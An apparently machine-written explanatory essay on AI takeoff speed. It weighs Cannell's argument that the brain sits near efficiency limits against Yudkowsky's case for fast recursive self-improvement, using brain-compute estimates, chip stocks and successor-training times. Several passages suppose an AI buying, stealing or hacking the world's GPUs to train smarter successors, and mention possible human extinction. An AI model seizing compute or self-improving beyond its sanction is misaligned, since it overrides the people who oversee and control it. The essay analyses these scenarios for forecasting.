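# How much room for efficiency above the human brain matters for AI takeoff speed

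## What headroom above the brain means and how it could affect takeoff

Headroom above the brain is the factor by which the best achievable machine would beat the human brain on some measure of efficiency. The brain runs on about 20 watts. Physics allows a thinking machine to be more efficient, though nobody knows by how much. Forecasters of artificial intelligence argue about headroom because it might affect takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff would last days to months, and a slow one would last years to decades.

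Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022) gives a simple argument linking headroom to takeoff speed. If the brain falls six orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) short of the practical physical limits on energy efficiency, hardware can improve about a millionfold after brain parity, the point at which a machine matches the brain on the measure in question. Cannell estimated that this would take perhaps two decades at the rates of progress at the time, but an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the work of improving AI, could make it happen much faster. If the brain is already near the limits, as Cannell thinks it is, engineers will have made most of the possible improvement by the time they reach parity. Little will remain for an intelligence explosion to speed up, so takeoff will be slower.

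A millionfold improvement, or six OOMs, in two decades means a doubling every year. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, puts the long-run improvement in computation per dollar at about 1.5 times a year, and at that rate a millionfold improvement takes 34 years. It puts the combined growth of all the inputs to AI at about tenfold a year, which would reach a millionfold in six years. The number of years of progress that six OOMs represents therefore depends on what is growing. OOMs also measure only how much progress there is to compress into a shorter period. Whether anyone can compress it depends on how fast research and manufacturing can go.

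### A ratio that needs a measure

Headroom is the efficiency of the best achievable machine divided by the efficiency of the brain, and the base-10 logarithm of that ratio is the number of OOMs. If the best machine managed 1e20 operations per joule (a 1 followed by twenty zeros) and the brain managed 1e14, the headroom would be 1e6, or six OOMs. The ratio is meaningful only if both figures measure the same thing. It also depends on whether "achievable" means what physics permits or what a factory could one day build at an affordable price.

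Published figures show how much these choices matter. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on the computing capacity of civilisations, estimates that the brain performs 5e13 to 5e15 operations per joule. Its ceiling is the Landauer limit, the physical bound on how many bits a machine can erase per joule, which is about 3.5e20 at room temperature. The paper describes the gap as roughly six orders of magnitude, though its own numbers give a range of 4.8 to 6.8, and it compares operations for the brain with erased bits for the ceiling. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that a low-precision arithmetic operation erases about ten bits, which would reduce the gap by one order of magnitude.

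*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) argues that comparisons of this kind are meaningful only with explicit conventions about where the system ends and which energy uses count. These conventions determine, for example, whether to include a data centre's cooling or the body that feeds a brain.

Much of the confusion, though, comes from mixing up different kinds of efficiency. Cannell lists six, but most of the argument about takeoff depends on three of them, defined slightly differently here.

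Energy efficiency is a property of the hardware, measured as computation per joule. If two phones with identical batteries run the same app and one lasts twice as long, that phone has the more energy-efficient chip.

Inference means running a system after it has been trained. Inference efficiency is how little computation, energy or money the trained system needs to do a given task.

Training efficiency is how little computation it takes to bring a system to a given level of skill. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes how researchers retrained six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The 2019 model reached that level with about 44 times less computation than AlexNet had needed.

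The energy used per operation and the number of operations needed to learn something can vary independently. A better chip, for example, doesn't reduce the number of operations a system needs to learn French. A brain could therefore be close to the limit on joules per operation and still use far more operations than necessary to learn. In that case, Cannell's argument would hold for chips but fail for software.

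Forecasters often combine hardware and software into one quantity, effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Doubling a lab's software efficiency therefore increases its effective compute as much as doubling its stock of chips. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and the rate is measured in FLOP/s. Genewein and colleagues get their tenfold annual growth by multiplying 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for more spending on hardware and 3 for more efficient algorithms. They round the product, 11.25, down to 10 and note that some estimates of the algorithmic factor are as high as 6.

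Effective compute is a convenient measure, but it includes the factor of 2.5 for spending, which has nothing to do with efficiency. A company that buys more chips raises its effective compute without changing how its efficiency compares with the brain's on any of the three measures. A limit on efficiency therefore doesn't by itself limit effective compute.

### What the brain does with 20 watts

Power consumption is the most certain of the brain's figures, although Cannell uses 10 watts and most writers use 20. That factor of two hardly matters in a dispute over factors of a million. The amount of computation the brain does is far less certain, because no instrument can measure it directly.

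The brain's energy budget sets a loose ceiling, since at 20 watts the Landauer limit allows at most about 1e22 bit erasures a second. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020), Kaplan, a physicist, accepted that bound but thought the true figure was almost certainly many orders of magnitude lower. He compared the method to capping the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election at the population of the world.

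Most later writers rely on the estimate in Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can. His main method adds up estimates for the brain's parts.

The estimate starts with the number of synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. The brain has roughly 1e11 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 1e14 to 1e15 synapses. This is multiplied by the average rate at which neurons fire. Many earlier estimates assumed 10 or even 100 spikes a second, and the experts Carlsmith spoke to tended to use 1 to 10. He chose a lower rate, mainly because of the energy spikes require. Lennie (2003) had calculated that neurons in the cortex have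 enough energy for an average of only 0.16 spikes a second, or 0.94 on assumptions that all underestimate the energy needed, and that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Electrodes may also miss the less active neurons, which would make the recorded average too high. Carlsmith settled on 0.1 to 1 spike a second, which gives 1e13 to 1e15 spikes arriving at synapses every second.

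What remains is the arithmetic that each arrival requires. In the simplest model, a spike nudges the voltage of the receiving neuron up or down by a fixed amount, and one addition captures that. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 FLOP per arrival in case the real process is more complicated:

- low end: 1e14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 1e13 FLOP/s
- high end: 1e15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 1e17 FLOP/s

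Determining whether each neuron fires also takes computation. In a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith budgets 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this. Over 1e11 neurons, that is 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, the same range as before. He guesses that learning also fits within this range and that the brain's other signalling, such as slow chemical messages, adds little. Overall, he thinks 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and he puts the chance that more than 1e21 is needed below 10%.

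These numbers are uncertain, as Carlsmith says himself. When he scaled up from models of the retina instead, he got anything from 1e12 to 1e20, depending on the model. Neuroscientists have had a wiring diagram of all 302 neurons in the nematode worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but as of his report nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. He also assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough, which in practice is often the harder requirement.

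Carlsmith estimated an amount of computation sufficient to do what the brain does, and he did not claim it was the minimum. He compares this to counting the bricks in the only bridge you know, which shows that this many bricks are enough but not how few a cleverer builder could use. Headroom depends on that unknown minimum. If some better design could do the brain's work on 1e12 FLOP/s, there would be a thousandfold of inference headroom below his central estimate, and counting synapses would not reveal it.

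Dividing the range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s by the brain's 20 watts gives an energy efficiency of 5e11 to 5e15 FLOP per joule. The ceiling in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* is about 5 to 9 OOMs higher, before any correction for units. A higher estimate of the brain's computation makes the brain look more efficient and leaves less headroom. Two people who agree on everything about chips can therefore disagree about the headroom by a factor of a thousand because they use different estimates for the brain.

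The usual reference point for training efficiency is a human lifetime of learning. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) multiplies 1e15 FLOP/s by 30 years, about 1e9 seconds, to get 1e24 FLOP. Carlsmith's full range would give 1e22 to 1e26. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, had already used the brain's computation from birth to age 32 as one of several guides to what it would take to train a transformative AI. According to Epoch AI's guide to that work, Cotra's median guess for the machine on this approach was about 1e28 FLOP. It is higher than the 1e24 for the brain partly because the things people build tend to be less efficient than nature's.

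Human learners start with a brain shaped by evolution. Cotra's median estimate for all the computation done by nervous systems over evolutionary history was about 1e41 FLOP. Counting that computation as part of human training makes the brain look 17 OOMs less efficient at training. Most of the takeoff literature leaves it out, on the view that today's engineers can work from what evolution and earlier research have already produced. Leaving it out is a choice, but one that seems reasonable for comparing one learner with another.

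### Room below the brain and room above it

Cannell's argument assumes that takeoff starts when AI is as efficient as the brain. But an AI can match human ability long before it matches human efficiency, because its owner can pay for more power and more chips. The first AI able to do a researcher's job might draw thousands of times the power of a researcher's brain, or need far more computation to train. In that case, takeoff would start while AI was still less efficient than the brain, and the first improvements would go toward catching up.

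In what it calls a toy calculation, Forethought's paper assumes that the first AI able to do all the work of an AI company's researchers takes 1e28 FLOP to train and then does as much per FLOP as a human expert. A human lifetime takes 1e24 FLOP, so training that AI would be four OOMs less efficient than training a person. Forethought widens this estimate to between two and six OOMs. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* estimates that the brain is 1.5 to 3.5 OOMs more energy-efficient than current AI hardware in sustained use.

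The total room for efficiency gains in a takeoff is the sum of the OOMs below the brain and the OOMs above it. If the first human-level AI trains four OOMs less efficiently than a person, and the best possible learner is three OOMs more efficient than a person, efficiency could improve by seven OOMs. Even if the brain were a perfect learner, there would still be room for four OOMs, a factor of ten thousand. At the recent growth rate of effective compute, four OOMs is about four years of progress, which AI researchers working at high speed might make much sooner.

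The evidence is also better for the stretch up to the brain's efficiency than for the stretch beyond it. The brain exists, so some physical system reaches that level of efficiency, even if nobody has shown that silicon can. Claims about efficiency above the brain's rest on arguments from physics or learning theory. Someone sceptical of headroom above the brain can therefore still accept a good deal of rapid progress after human-level AI. Cannell's simple version leaves out this possibility because it has AI reach human-level ability and the brain's efficiency at the same time.

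How much headroom above the brain matters for takeoff speed depends partly on where takeoff starts and ends. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom measured takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence, and headroom arguments mostly follow that usage. Tom Davidson's takeoff report for Open Philanthropy starts earlier, at AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and stops at 100%. The median takeoff in his simulations lasted about three years, nearly all of it at or below human level, where headroom above the brain hardly matters. He guessed that going from human level to superintelligence would take less than a year. Genewein and colleagues set a demanding endpoint, a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and they leave open whether the transformation will take months or decades.

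Forecasters who agree on these definitions still hold four different views on what headroom implies. Some, like Cannell, think the brain is near the practical limits and expect a slow takeoff for that reason. Others think it falls many orders of magnitude short, in energy efficiency or as a learner, which would leave plenty of room for a fast takeoff. A third group doubts that the distance matters much, since AI could outperform people through numbers and speed without ever being more efficient than a brain. Forethought's modelling suggests that the distance to the limits mostly determines how far an intelligence explosion goes before it fizzles out, while its early pace depends on how much AI speeds up research at the start and how much further progress each increase in research effort produces.

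## The case that the brain is near practical limits and takeoff will be slow

Cannell set out the physics behind this view in *Brain Efficiency* and applied it to takeoff a year later in two posts, *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) and *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023). Both respond to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who thinks a roughly human-level AI could rewrite itself into something vastly more intelligent. "Foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff. Cannell uses it to mean an AI going from one person's ability to a whole civilisation's within days or hours.

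A leap of that size needs many OOMs of improvement from somewhere. Cannell treats an AI's intelligence, I, as subject to two limits, one from energy and one from money:

- I ≤ (I per FLOP) × (FLOP per joule) × joules
- I ≤ (I per FLOP) × (FLOP per dollar) × dollars

Better software raises the first factor, better chips raise the second, and a bigger budget raises the third. Cannell argues that none of them can rise by many OOMs in a few days. His case has four premises:

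1. Conventional chips cannot become much more energy-efficient than the brain.
2. On given hardware, a mind cannot think much faster than a brain without giving up memory.
3. The brain's circuits and ways of learning are already close to the best available, so better software will not suddenly supply many OOMs.
4. That leaves using more chips, and the world has too few of them to train much smarter successors within days.

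On the first premise, Cannell concludes that the brain is probably within about one order of magnitude of the thermodynamic limits for a conventional computer of its size, and within a few orders of magnitude of the limits for a computer of any size. Critics dispute the energy he assigns to bits, synapses and wires, notably in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), but much of the rest of his case can be judged separately.

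### Why a slow machine with a large memory might win

Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second. Computers are roughly a million times faster on both counts, which suggests that a machine could think a million times faster than a person.

Cannell thinks the brain is slow because running faster would take more energy. He estimates that a machine with as many synapses as the brain and the same energy use per operation would need 10 watts at 1 kHz, 10 kilowatts at 1 MHz and 10 megawatts at 1 GHz. With only 10 watts available, making the machine a thousand times faster would therefore mean giving it about a thousandth of the memory.

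Cannell thinks the large, slow machine is the better choice because a learner has to store what it has learned. He estimates that a person takes in about 1e15 bits over a lifetime, after compression. The brain's 2e14 or so synapses hold about 5 bits each, which also comes to 1e15 bits, and he doubts that this is a coincidence. He adds that primates, whales and elephants evolved very large brains separately, and that all three lineages live for 40 years or more. The match between the two numbers is weak evidence, though, because the lifetime figure counts about ten billion glances at 100,000 bits each, and a brain doesn't need to keep most of that detail.

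The same trade-off affects GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI. Cannell estimated that a single GPU from 2021 could do as many operations per second as a brain but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold a brain-sized network, so storing one would take about 1,000 GPUs. Together, those GPUs could do 1,000 times as many operations per second as a brain, but Cannell says they would run about 1,000 copies of the network at brain speed rather than one copy 1,000 times faster.

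The traffic between a GPU's memory and its arithmetic units limits how fast it can run a single mind. At each step of thought, the GPU has to fetch all the network's weights, which are the strengths of its connections. *Doom from Foom #2* estimates that a high-end GPU of 2023 has 100 gigabytes of memory and can do 1e15 FLOP/s, but only about 1e12 memory operations a second. If each memory operation fetches one byte, the GPU can read its whole memory about ten times a second, and faster arithmetic would not change that. It can do about 1,000 calculations with each weight it fetches, but a single mind needs only one or two per step. The spare arithmetic is useful only for running other copies of the same mind, which can share the fetched weights while thinking about different things.

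The brain avoids moving weights around because each synapse both stores a weight and applies it. Only the outputs of neurons have to travel any distance, and there are about 10,000 times fewer outputs than weights. On Cannell's figures for wires, reading a brain's worth of weights across 3 centimetres of GPU takes about 3 kilojoules per step, or 300 kilowatts at 100 steps a second. Divided among 1,000 copies, that is 300 watts each. He puts the total at 1 kilowatt or less per copy.

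If this is right, the first human-level AIs will become numerous before they become fast. A thousand copies can divide up work that splits into separate parts, but they help much less when each step depends on the result of the last.

The exact numbers are rough. In 2023 Cannell put the brain's capacity at about 10 terabytes, which would fit on 100 GPUs with 100 gigabytes each. A more basic problem is that AI companies did not have to build brain-sized networks. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* acknowledges that the same amount of computation can train either a brain-sized model on one lifetime of experience or a model 100 times smaller on far more. Cannell estimated that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had trained on about 50 human lifetimes' worth of data, and that GPT-4 might have trained on 1,000. A smaller model can run faster because it has fewer weights to fetch. Cannell thought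 such models reasoned less flexibly as a result, since GPT-4 knew far more than any person but seemed to lack much of an expert's ability to handle new problems. The speed limit therefore matters only if the highest levels of ability require a memory as large as the brain's, and the trade-off alone does not show that they do.

Chip makers are also easing the memory constraint. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares growth in raw arithmetic with growth in the capacity to run AI agents, measured by an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Over the year, arithmetic grew 2.6 times and inference capacity 4.6 times. Cannell himself expects that later "neuromorphic" chips, which combine memory and arithmetic as synapses do, will run minds at far more than the brain's 100 steps a second, so his speed limit applies mainly to the first human-level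 AIs, running on GPUs.

### Circuits, convergence and the room left in software

Cannell's evidence on circuits comes mostly from vision. People recognise a complex image in 100 milliseconds to a second. Each stage of processing, in which neurons collect a few spikes and pass on a result, takes about 10 milliseconds, so recognition takes between a dozen and a hundred sequential steps. Cannell infers that the brain's circuits are close to the minimum possible depth, where depth is the number of sequential steps. If so, the fastest possible thinker would have to be shallow and highly parallel, like the brain.

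A computation that takes few steps can still use many operations. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* gave the example of a programmer who has to calculate a sine. If the answer is due within two clock ticks, the programmer has to store a giant table of answers. With 200 ticks, a short calculation will do. Evolution had only slow parts to work with, so it may have arrived at methods that use a lot of memory and hardware to save steps. Cannell replied that this way of counting leaves out the energy needed to fetch data from distant memory, and that including it generally favours parallel methods with nearby memory. His reply relies on his disputed estimates for wires, so this part of the argument still depends on the thermodynamics.

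Cannell argues more broadly that evolution and engineering have converged on similar designs. The first area of the cortex to process vision responds to simple local patterns in the image. Artificial networks trained on natural images learn similar features in their early layers, so reliably that Cannell treats a failure to do so as a sign of a bug. There is also a mathematical explanation for why such features compress images well. *Doom from Foom #2* extends the point to intelligence in general. Evolution explored circuits for intelligence for hundreds of millions of years and reached similar solutions in distant lineages. Researchers then arrived at what Cannell considers the same solution, neural networks that approximate Bayesian inference, the ideal rule for updating beliefs on evidence. He argues that if two such different searches reached the same solution, a design that is many OOMs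 better probably either doesn't exist or is very hard to find.

This evidence is weaker if the two searches were not independent, and researchers took the idea of a neural network from the brain. Cannell answers that researchers also tried many other approaches, which did worse. Another commenter thought that the similar efficiency of brains and artificial networks was weak evidence against an undiscovered third kind of algorithm better than both. Cannell considered the evidence much stronger because, he argued, biology has turned out to be near-optimal on so many other measures. For example, he says that cells copy DNA using close to the minimum possible energy.

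The convergence is clearest in early vision, which is very different from scientific research. In footnotes, Cannell sets aside the efficiency of the methods people learn and use to discover physical theories or design AI algorithms, and accepts that the case for inefficiency is "quite strong" for newer tasks such as multiplying large numbers. This is a large exception, because an intelligence explosion would depend on AI research, which is also a recent task.

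Cannell also compared how much data brains and machines need to learn, and wherever he found a gap, the brain needed less. He found the two roughly level in vision. In the board game Go, DeepMind's AlphaZero matched human champions after about 40,000 games, about as many as a professional plays in ten years, although it examined many more imagined positions for each move. In language, he estimated that models like GPT-3 would need 3 to 4 OOMs more words than a person to reach human performance, and he attributed part of that gap to people's richer and better-chosen experience.

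Cannell does not expect those gaps to produce a takeoff. He says he has found potential for "perhaps a few OOM improvement here or there", but that much of it will be needed just to reach powerful human-level AI. In Forethought's toy calculation, a large gap remains at that point. This disagreement matters as much to takeoff speed as the one over the limits, and the convergence argument does not settle it.

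Cannell expects AI software to stay close to what its hardware allows, as video game software has. Each new console allowed new techniques, and within a few years good programmers were getting nearly everything they could out of it. No amount of clever programming will make a modern game engine run on an Atari 2600. But game programmers knew fairly well what a game had to draw on the screen, and nobody has a comparable specification for intelligence.

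One critic objected that Cannell's case about software was far weaker than his case about hardware. The hardware case at least includes every step from the laws of physics to the conclusion that no conventional machine can beat the brain by much. The software case lacks those steps for general reasoning and relies instead on a demonstration that vision takes few steps and on the successes of deep learning. Cannell accepted that the software case was softer and less quantitative, but said that his track record supported it. He had predicted well in advance that AI would progress by scaling up general learning networks, and he thought that the resulting scaling laws, together with the brain's efficiency, left some room for better software but not much.

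That prediction succeeded, and its success counts against the idea that intelligence depends on a secret trick. But it is much weaker evidence about headroom, because a scaling law describes how performance improves as a given kind of system gets more computation. A better algorithm could follow the same sort of curve and need a thousand times less computation at every point, so the third premise is the weakest of the four.

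### How quickly an AI could train its successor

The fourth premise is that an AI could not get new hardware quickly. New chips take months or years to design and make, so a takeoff lasting days would have to use existing ones. In a comment on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), Cannell called GPU production "by far the current bottleneck". Yudkowsky has suggested that an AI could get around this with nanotechnology, but Cannell considers cells to be about as good as practical nanomachines get, and a computer made of brain tissue would take years to train.

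On Cannell's account, an AI improves itself by designing a better architecture or learning algorithm and then training a successor from scratch. The time needed for training therefore limits how fast the cycle can go. His calculation in *Doom from Foom #2* goes as follows:

- Training a human-level AI takes 1e24 to 1e26 FLOP. He gets this from the computation a brain does in about 30 years, with an allowance for the GPU's slow memory.
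- Fewer than a million high-end GPUs existed in 2023, and each could do about 1e15 FLOP/s.
- All of them together could do 1e6 × 1e15 × 86,400 seconds, or about 1e26 FLOP a day.
- Each further level of ability takes ten times as much computation as the last. He notes that the gap between successive GPT models looks more like a hundredfold.

If human-level AI takes 1e26 FLOP, the next level takes 1e27, which would occupy all the world's high-end GPUs for 12 days. If human-level AI takes only 1e24, the first two levels above it would together take little more than a day. Cannell says that perhaps three levels would then be possible in a week, but by his own numbers the third alone would take another 12 days.

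Even this requires several unlikely things at once. The AI would need the money or the hacking ability to take over most of the world's GPUs. Cannell guessed that only about 10% were available to rent, and that renting all the best ones would cost over $1 million an hour. The AI would also need a design far better than those of competing teams. Training across the whole planet would have to work about as well as training in one place, or each cycle would take 10 to 100 times longer. Finally, human-level training would have to fall at the low end of his range.

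The stock of chips has since grown enormously. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia GPU that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. An H100 does about 1e15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, the rate Cannell assumed. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch's finding that just over 60 large data centres, running or under construction in July 2026, represent about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power. This implies a world total of about 44 million. Sales and growth figures give a similar total. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts sales up to the end of 2025 at about 20 million, and *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, which would bring 20 million to about 40 million by July.

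With 44 million chips, the world could do about 4e27 FLOP a day. For any given training requirement, Cannell's bound has loosened by a factor of about 44, or 1.6 orders of magnitude, in a little over three years.

Cannell's range for the training compute required also now looks too low for an AI that could do all the work of human researchers at AI companies. He thought that GPT-4 might have used 1e25 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of four to five each year, although data on closed models are limited after early 2025. Extending that trend from Cannell's figure for GPT-4, which was released in March 2023, gives about 2e27 to 4e27 FLOP for a frontier model in late 2026, though the true figure could easily differ by a factor of several. If this extrapolation is roughly right, frontier runs passed the top of Cannell's range in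 2024, and AI companies still rely on human researchers.

The table shows how long it would take to train an AI one level above human, depending on how much compute human-level AI requires. The third row uses the extrapolated frontier run, and the fourth uses the 1e28 FLOP from Forethought's toy calculation. The last column uses the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

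| Training a human-level AI | Training the next level | All high-end GPUs, 2023 | All AI chips, mid-2026 | OpenAI's chips, end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1e24 FLOP | 1e25 FLOP | 3 hours | 4 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| 1e26 FLOP | 1e27 FLOP | 12 days | 6 hours | 7 days |
| 3e27 FLOP | 3e28 FLOP | 11 months | 8 days | 7 months |
| 1e28 FLOP | 1e29 FLOP | 3 years | 26 days | 1.9 years |

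These times are too short because they assume every chip runs at its peak rate, which real training never achieves. At 8-bit precision, they would be about half as long.

Within Cannell's original range, the bound no longer rules out much. Even at 1e26 FLOP, the world's chips could train the next level in an afternoon and the one after that in under three days. In the more realistic third and fourth rows, a single level would still take one to four weeks with every AI chip on Earth. Training runs have grown faster than the stock of chips. All the high-end GPUs of 2023 could have repeated GPT-4's training in about three hours, while all the chips of mid-2026 would take about 19 hours to repeat a run of 3e27 FLOP.

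Seizing the world's chips is not much easier than it was, since they still belong to many owners. Epoch AI finds that five companies held 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025. But an AI may not need to seize chips, because a company that wanted its AI to train a successor could assign its own chips to the job. OpenAI's chips alone now exceed the world stock in Cannell's calculation.

The bound also depends on the third premise. Cannell presents the bound as a limit on takeoff without software improvement, so it assumes each level takes ten times the compute of the one before. If an AI found a training method ten times more efficient, the next level would need no more compute than the last. Its training run would then take 3e27 FLOP, or about 20 days on OpenAI's chips instead of seven months.

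Some improvements may not need a full training run. A commenter on *Doom from Foom #2* imagined AI researchers who would mostly adjust existing models and combine their parts, with only occasional large runs. Cannell agreed with much of this, including that AI researchers would speed up AI research, but he maintained that large runs would remain very important as long as they were the only way for such models to acquire new long-term knowledge.

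It is also unclear how much difference one level makes. Cannell estimates that a human brain gets only about ten times the training computation of other primates' brains, mainly because it is about three times larger and spends about three times as long developing. On his scale, a single level therefore separates people from apes. Another commenter asked why AI could not make a similar leap past humans. Cannell attributes the human leap to language, which let knowledge build up across generations instead of dying with each animal, and he thinks a transition of that kind can happen only once. AI systems already learn from what people have written, so they start with the benefits of that transition. This account of human history is plausible, but it gives little reason to be confident about what the next tenfold increase would bring.

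### What Cannell concedes

Cannell's limits apply to conventional computers, which discard information and so must dissipate at least the Landauer minimum of energy. He accepts that reversible computers, which avoid discarding information, could in principle be far more energy-efficient. But he expects them to be much larger, slower or less reliable, and to reach the scale of a brain only after human-level AI has been built on conventional chips.

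Cannell also expects AI to surpass human level. AI systems can copy themselves, keep learning indefinitely and, with enough resources, run much faster than people. *Brain Efficiency* ends with the prospect of up to a trillion brain-scale agents running on the world's near-future power supply, and an economy at least 100 times larger. He thinks AI could cause human extinction, most likely by gradually outcompeting people economically.

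He considers a takeoff of hours or days possible but unlikely. He would take it more seriously if there were evidence that matching the brain needs computation at the low end of his range, breakthroughs in decentralised training, a large increase in the supply of chips that an AI could easily obtain, or a faster Moore's law, the long-running trend towards smaller and cheaper transistors. In 2023 he forecast mostly smooth but transformative progress, leading to a singularity around 2048.

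Many fast takeoffs would be slower than the one *Doom from Foom #2* argues against. One of its commenters expected software to improve by about two orders of magnitude, give or take one, over 6 to 12 months once AI could help build its successors. That is far faster than ordinary progress but slow enough to leave time for several full training runs.

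## The case that the brain is far from the limits and takeoff can be fast

Yudkowsky thinks the brain is a poor guide to how little computation a mind needs. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a mostly imaginary dialogue, he attacks forecasts that use the amount of computation in a brain to predict when AI will arrive. He is confident that someone who really understood intelligence could match a human mind with fewer operations per second than the brain usefully performs. Little of the essay is about takeoff. He argues for a fast takeoff in an older paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), where he asks how much an AI would gain by using its intelligence to improve itself.

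### Old neurons and young software

To fire again after a spike, a neuron has to pump thousands of ions across each stretch of its membrane. Yudkowsky concludes that the brain's computation is about half a million times (5.7 OOMs) less efficient than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature. Cannell disputes the relevance of this figure. Yudkowsky contrasts the brain with ATP synthase, the protein that makes the molecule cells use for energy. ATP synthase may be close to 100% efficient, but it has been evolving for more than 1.5 billion years. Neurons are younger, and the brain's methods for general intelligence are much younger still. If neurons are still so wasteful, he argues, the brain's software for general intelligence will not be even 1% efficient.

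Cannell thought Yudkowsky most likely meant that a machine could match the brain using a millionth of the energy. But Yudkowsky's conclusion is about software, and he uses the energy figure as an example of how far evolution falls short. Without that example, he would still have his argument that evolution has had little time to refine human intelligence. Even if evolution brought neurons close to practical limits over half a billion years, it has had only about five million years to improve whatever separates people from *Australopithecus*, an ape-like ancestor.

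Cannell replies that evolution added little in that time except a larger brain and a longer period of learning, so the important software would be as old as brains themselves. Yudkowsky agrees that the anatomy has hardly changed but thinks most of the difference lies in the algorithms. He argues that evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a fourfold enlargement had been enough to produce a human, it would probably have happened much sooner. But large brains use a lot of energy and make childbirth difficult, which could explain the delay just as well. The argument from age is a reason to expect some slack in the brain's software, but we can't use it to estimate how many orders of magnitude there are.

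### How self-improvement could run away

Room for efficiency above the human brain makes takeoff fast only if an AI can exploit it quickly. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to k = 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction took two minutes to double only because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Without the delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. In the analogy, k is the return on each round of an AI's self-improvement, and the delay is the time a round takes.

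Yudkowsky expects an AI to rewrite its software before it builds any chip factories, because small, quick gains can compound into more than a large, slow one. He compares an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns 0.1% in an hour, which would grow more than 6,000-fold if compounded hourly for a year. The AI could also buy or steal time on existing computers. The headroom in its software would limit how far this self-improvement could go. He expected it to go far enough for the AI to predict the structure of proteins, and thought molecular nanotechnology would probably follow soon after. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved structure prediction for single proteins in 2020, but molecular nanotechnology has not followed.

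His evidence that k could be well above 1 comes from human evolution. By his figures, it took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million more to get to *Homo sapiens*, so the later gains do not seem to have been much harder. He also argues from population genetics that brain evolution would have nearly stopped if each improvement had brought a much smaller advantage than the last. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a population of N individuals, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. With a 3% advantage and 500,000 individuals, the chance is 6% and the spread takes 875 generations. Brain evolution continued even though smarter brains did not help find the next mutation, whereas an AI could use each gain in intelligence to look for the next.

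Yudkowsky had already considered Cannell's later objection that humans owe their lead to language and that such a step happens only once. He accepts that our ancestors crossed thresholds of this kind, but doubts that so young a species is already 99% of the way across. People pass on knowledge slowly, by talking, whereas AIs could copy whole skills. He also admits that the first 1% might bring most of the benefit, and we can't tell from fossils whether it does.

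Differences between people are more direct evidence of room above the average brain. The mathematician John von Neumann did far more scientific work than an average person, with a brain that was not visibly much larger. A commenter on *Doom from Foom #2* asked why software could not go further in whatever direction Einstein's brain differed from the average. Cannell replied that fame exaggerates differences in ability, and that if much better brains were possible, some of the 100 billion people who have ever lived should have been ten or a hundred times better than von Neumann. The absence of such people is fair evidence about what ordinary human genes can produce, but weaker evidence about designs that don't have to grow in a womb or run on 20 watts.

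### Long chains of steps

Neurons are so slow that a brain can do only about 100 sequential steps per second, while a processor can do billions. A machine that does 1,000 operations in sequence can imitate one that does 1,000 at once, but the reverse is not always possible, because some steps need the results of earlier ones. Yudkowsky imagines running a spreadsheet on a computer with a clock speed of 100 Hz. It might need a billion processors, mostly looking up stored answers, even though the calculation itself takes few operations. If brains have to work this wastefully, a serial machine could do the same thinking with far fewer operations, and the world's existing chips could support many more minds, or much larger ones.

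Cannell objects that hardware has moved toward parallelism instead. A large chip has almost 100 billion transistors, and a purely serial processor leaves most of them idle. AI has advanced on GPUs, running networks that do a huge number of operations in parallel over relatively few steps. Yudkowsky himself noted in 2013 that serial speeds had barely risen since 2004. This doesn't refute the asymmetry, which concerns how many operations a task needs. But a method that needs a thousand times fewer operations doesn't help if the chip performs them ten thousand times more slowly, and nobody has found an efficient serial algorithm for general intelligence.

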